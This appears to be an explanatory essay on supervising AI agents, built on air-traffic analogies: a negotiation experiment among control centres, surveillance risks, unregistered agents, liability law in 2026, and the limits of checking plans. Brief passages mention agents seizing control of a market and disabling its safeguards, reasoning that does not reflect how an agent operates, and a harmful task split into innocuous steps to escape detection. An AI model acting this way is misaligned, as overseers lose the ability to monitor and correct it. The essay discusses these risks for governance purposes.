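*Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which self-interested agents bargain while an overseer adjusts the conditions. Its example is a US programme for congested airspace, in which airlines submit several possible routes for each flight and a central command centre chooses among them. In the experiment, regional control centres chose the routes instead, and each tried to reduce congestion in its own airspace.

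The centres bargain with credits. Suppose plan X costs centre A nothing and centre B 4, plan Y costs A 10 and B nothing, and a credit is worth one unit of cost to both. The centres take turns offering each other one more credit to accept the plan they prefer. After three offers from A and two from B, B would lose 1 under plan X (its cost of 4 minus A's 3 credits) and 2 under plan Y (the credits it has offered). B therefore accepts X, which has the lower total cost, and A's credits cover part of B's cost. Neither centre has to reveal what a credit is worth to it.

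Bargaining can choose only among the plans on offer, and all of them may be poor. The overseer therefore influences how the centres draw up their plans. Each centre has a limited reserve of credits. If a deal would cost one of them more than its reserve, the deal fails and another round begins. In round *r*, each centre must look for the plan that minimises

(its own cost + the weighted costs of centres that overspent) / *r*.

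In round *r* the weights add up to *r* − 1, so each centre considers only its own costs in the first round, but by the fourth the weighted costs count three times as much as its own. The centres still choose the final plan by bargaining.

A tax parameter, *κ*, controls how strongly the overseer intervenes. A credit is worth 1/(*κR*) to a centre with a reserve of *R* credits. Raising *κ* makes credits worth less, so centres need more of them to persuade each other, overspend more often and go through more rounds. Im and colleagues prove that the process takes at most *κB* rounds, rounded up to a whole number, where *B* is the largest difference in cost between two plans for any one centre. With *B* = 5 and *κ* = 2, the limit is ten rounds.

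The researchers simulated the centres in Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta, which had to agree on routes for 30 flights. With five options per flight, there were about 9 × 10²⁰ possible plans. The researchers varied the reserves and *κ* across 10,000 trials.

When credits were worth a lot, 98.4% of the trials ended after one round, before the overseer had any influence. When credits were worth little, 90.3% of the trials ended with less total congestion than after the first round, and 79.1% spread it more evenly. Under the strongest oversight, the results came close to those of a central optimiser with full information. Majority voting did much worse. A few negotiated plans slightly beat the central optimiser, but this happened because the search for plans was randomised and does not show that central planning is inferior.

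The median computing time was four seconds, and 95% of trials took less than 49 seconds, excluding communication delays. That is fast enough to plan routes but not to prevent an imminent collision.

The experiment is good evidence that light oversight can improve bargaining, but it tested only one traffic situation, with the same flights and routes in every trial. All three centres actually belong to the FAA, so their separate ownership was an assumption. Every centre also followed the rules, and the overseer could calculate congestion from shared traffic data. An overseer of personal assistants would have no such data on how much a user minds a later flight, so it would have to rely on what the assistants reported.

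### Who runs the centre

Whoever controls the register, the logs or the power to halt agents could misuse that control. If people delegate much of their daily business to agents, the agents' records will also reveal what those people do. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that governments or AI companies could use such records for surveillance, and that a handful of cloud companies would be able to monitor much of society. Tomašev and colleagues add that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might seize central control of a supervised market and disable its safeguards or turn them against others.

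One reply is to collect less data and restrict who can read it. An overseer may need only totals, while investigators could obtain a named person's records after showing a compelling need. Another is to appoint several independent overseers. *Virtual Agent Economies* also describes identifiers that owners create and control themselves, without a central authority. An agent would build its reputation from statements signed by others, such as confirmation that it had completed a sale. But a buyer who checks such a statement must trust whoever signed it, so a few widely trusted issuers could become new centres of power.

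Dividing the work among separate bodies limits the damage any one of them can do. For example, one body can register identities without access to the agents' logs, and another can halt trading without knowing every user's name. As with the American car certificates, this works only if the bodies do not pool their records.

A central coordinator must also give owners a reason to join. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites a theoretical study of traffic by Geffner and colleagues, in which a planner that directly controlled most vehicles could not both satisfy each participant and withstand competition. In that model, traffic could reach the best overall result only if planners competed.

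### Agents that stay outside

Anyone can download a capable model and run an agent on a private computer, where no AI company attaches an identifier or keeps a log. The agent's owner may also have a motive to hide it.

*Visibility into AI Agents* proposes two partial solutions. Cloud companies could detect deployments that use a lot of computing power and ask for proof that the user keeps proper records. Services such as banks could require identifiers from agents, including those running on private machines. However, agents can also use web pages meant for people, and tests for telling people from software are unreliable. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest making the official channel for agents attractive, with simpler pages and higher request limits.

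If requirements were so strict that every useful service admitted only agents from certified companies, users would have to accept those companies' terms and prices. It is more reasonable to require identifiers first where the stakes are high, such as on scientific platforms that handle dangerous pathogens. A free certificate service could help small owners comply, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt did for website encryption.

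### Liability and the law in 2026

Tracing a harmful act to an agent does not settle who should be held liable for it. *Virtual Agent Economies* lists seven possible causes, including a fault in the model, bad data, a malicious user, an attack by another agent, and an interaction that nobody intended. The developer might be responsible for a fault in the model and the user for malicious use, but nobody is obviously responsible for an unintended interaction.

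One approach is modeled on company law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity for what its employees do. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents do business through legal entities. A public register would list each entity's owners and its agents' signing keys, so a business partner could check an agent's authority in milliseconds. But an entity without money could not compensate anyone, so the proposal would work best with deposits or compulsory insurance.

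Existing law does much less than these proposals would. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents by April 2026, and the United States had no federal law on AI identity. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its user's instructions. The Act also provides for a register of systems in listed high-risk areas. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this register records a system and its provider but does not control what the system does, and probably leaves out most agents.

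*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer in China that links agents to verified people while keeping those people anonymous to the platforms their agents use. A person proves their identity once and then registers each agent's key separately. Some sub-agents inherit the link from the agent that created them.

So far, a coordinator of different owners' agents would also have little to coordinate. Reid and colleagues interviewed selected companies and found that, by mid-2026, few had deliberately connected agents into larger systems. Most used agents for internal work that staff or software could check, or for narrow tasks such as answering customers. Common message standards exist, including Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, and consumers' own agents are beginning to use companies' services. Encounters between different owners'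 agents are not yet routine, which leaves time to test oversight but also means there is almost no evidence from practice.

### Plans that radar cannot check

Air traffic control depends on a few numbers that describe an aircraft well. Radar measures its position without relying on the crew's reports, and physics limits how far it can go before the next measurement. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 3 kilometres in the 12 seconds between updates of the Zurich radar, so the controller always knows roughly where it is.

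No such short description exists for an AI agent. Its next action depends on its model, instructions, tools, memory and everything it has read for the task. *AI Identity* notes that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential can identify an agent without showing what it will do. Anyone with the model's weights can also run many copies, and an agent may keep no memory from one session to the next. It can therefore be unclear whether an agent is the same one that earned a good reputation earlier.

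An overseer could ask agents to state their plans. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by Noam Kolt, observes that agents can automatically record their activities in detail, but that their written reasoning may not reflect how they operate. A stated plan cannot be independently confirmed, like a position that an aircraft broadcasts outside radar coverage. If models' written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what they do, stated plans will become less useful to an overseer.

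An agent's actions are easier to check than its plans. Banks have their own records of payments, and code repositories have their own records of changes, regardless of what the agent's log contains. These systems can also control agents without knowing their plans. A bank can cap an agent's payments without knowing what the agent plans to buy, just as Dresner and Stone's junction manager can assign slots without knowing passengers' destinations.

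This protects the bank's customers, but it cannot detect harm that no single service can observe. Agents can divide a harmful task into steps that each look ordinary, and price-fixing is visible only when the behaviour of several sellers is compared. Somebody would have to combine records from many services to detect such patterns, and critics of central oversight fear that concentration of data. Air traffic controllers rarely face this problem, because aircraft come into conflict only where their paths meet, and radar covers that place.
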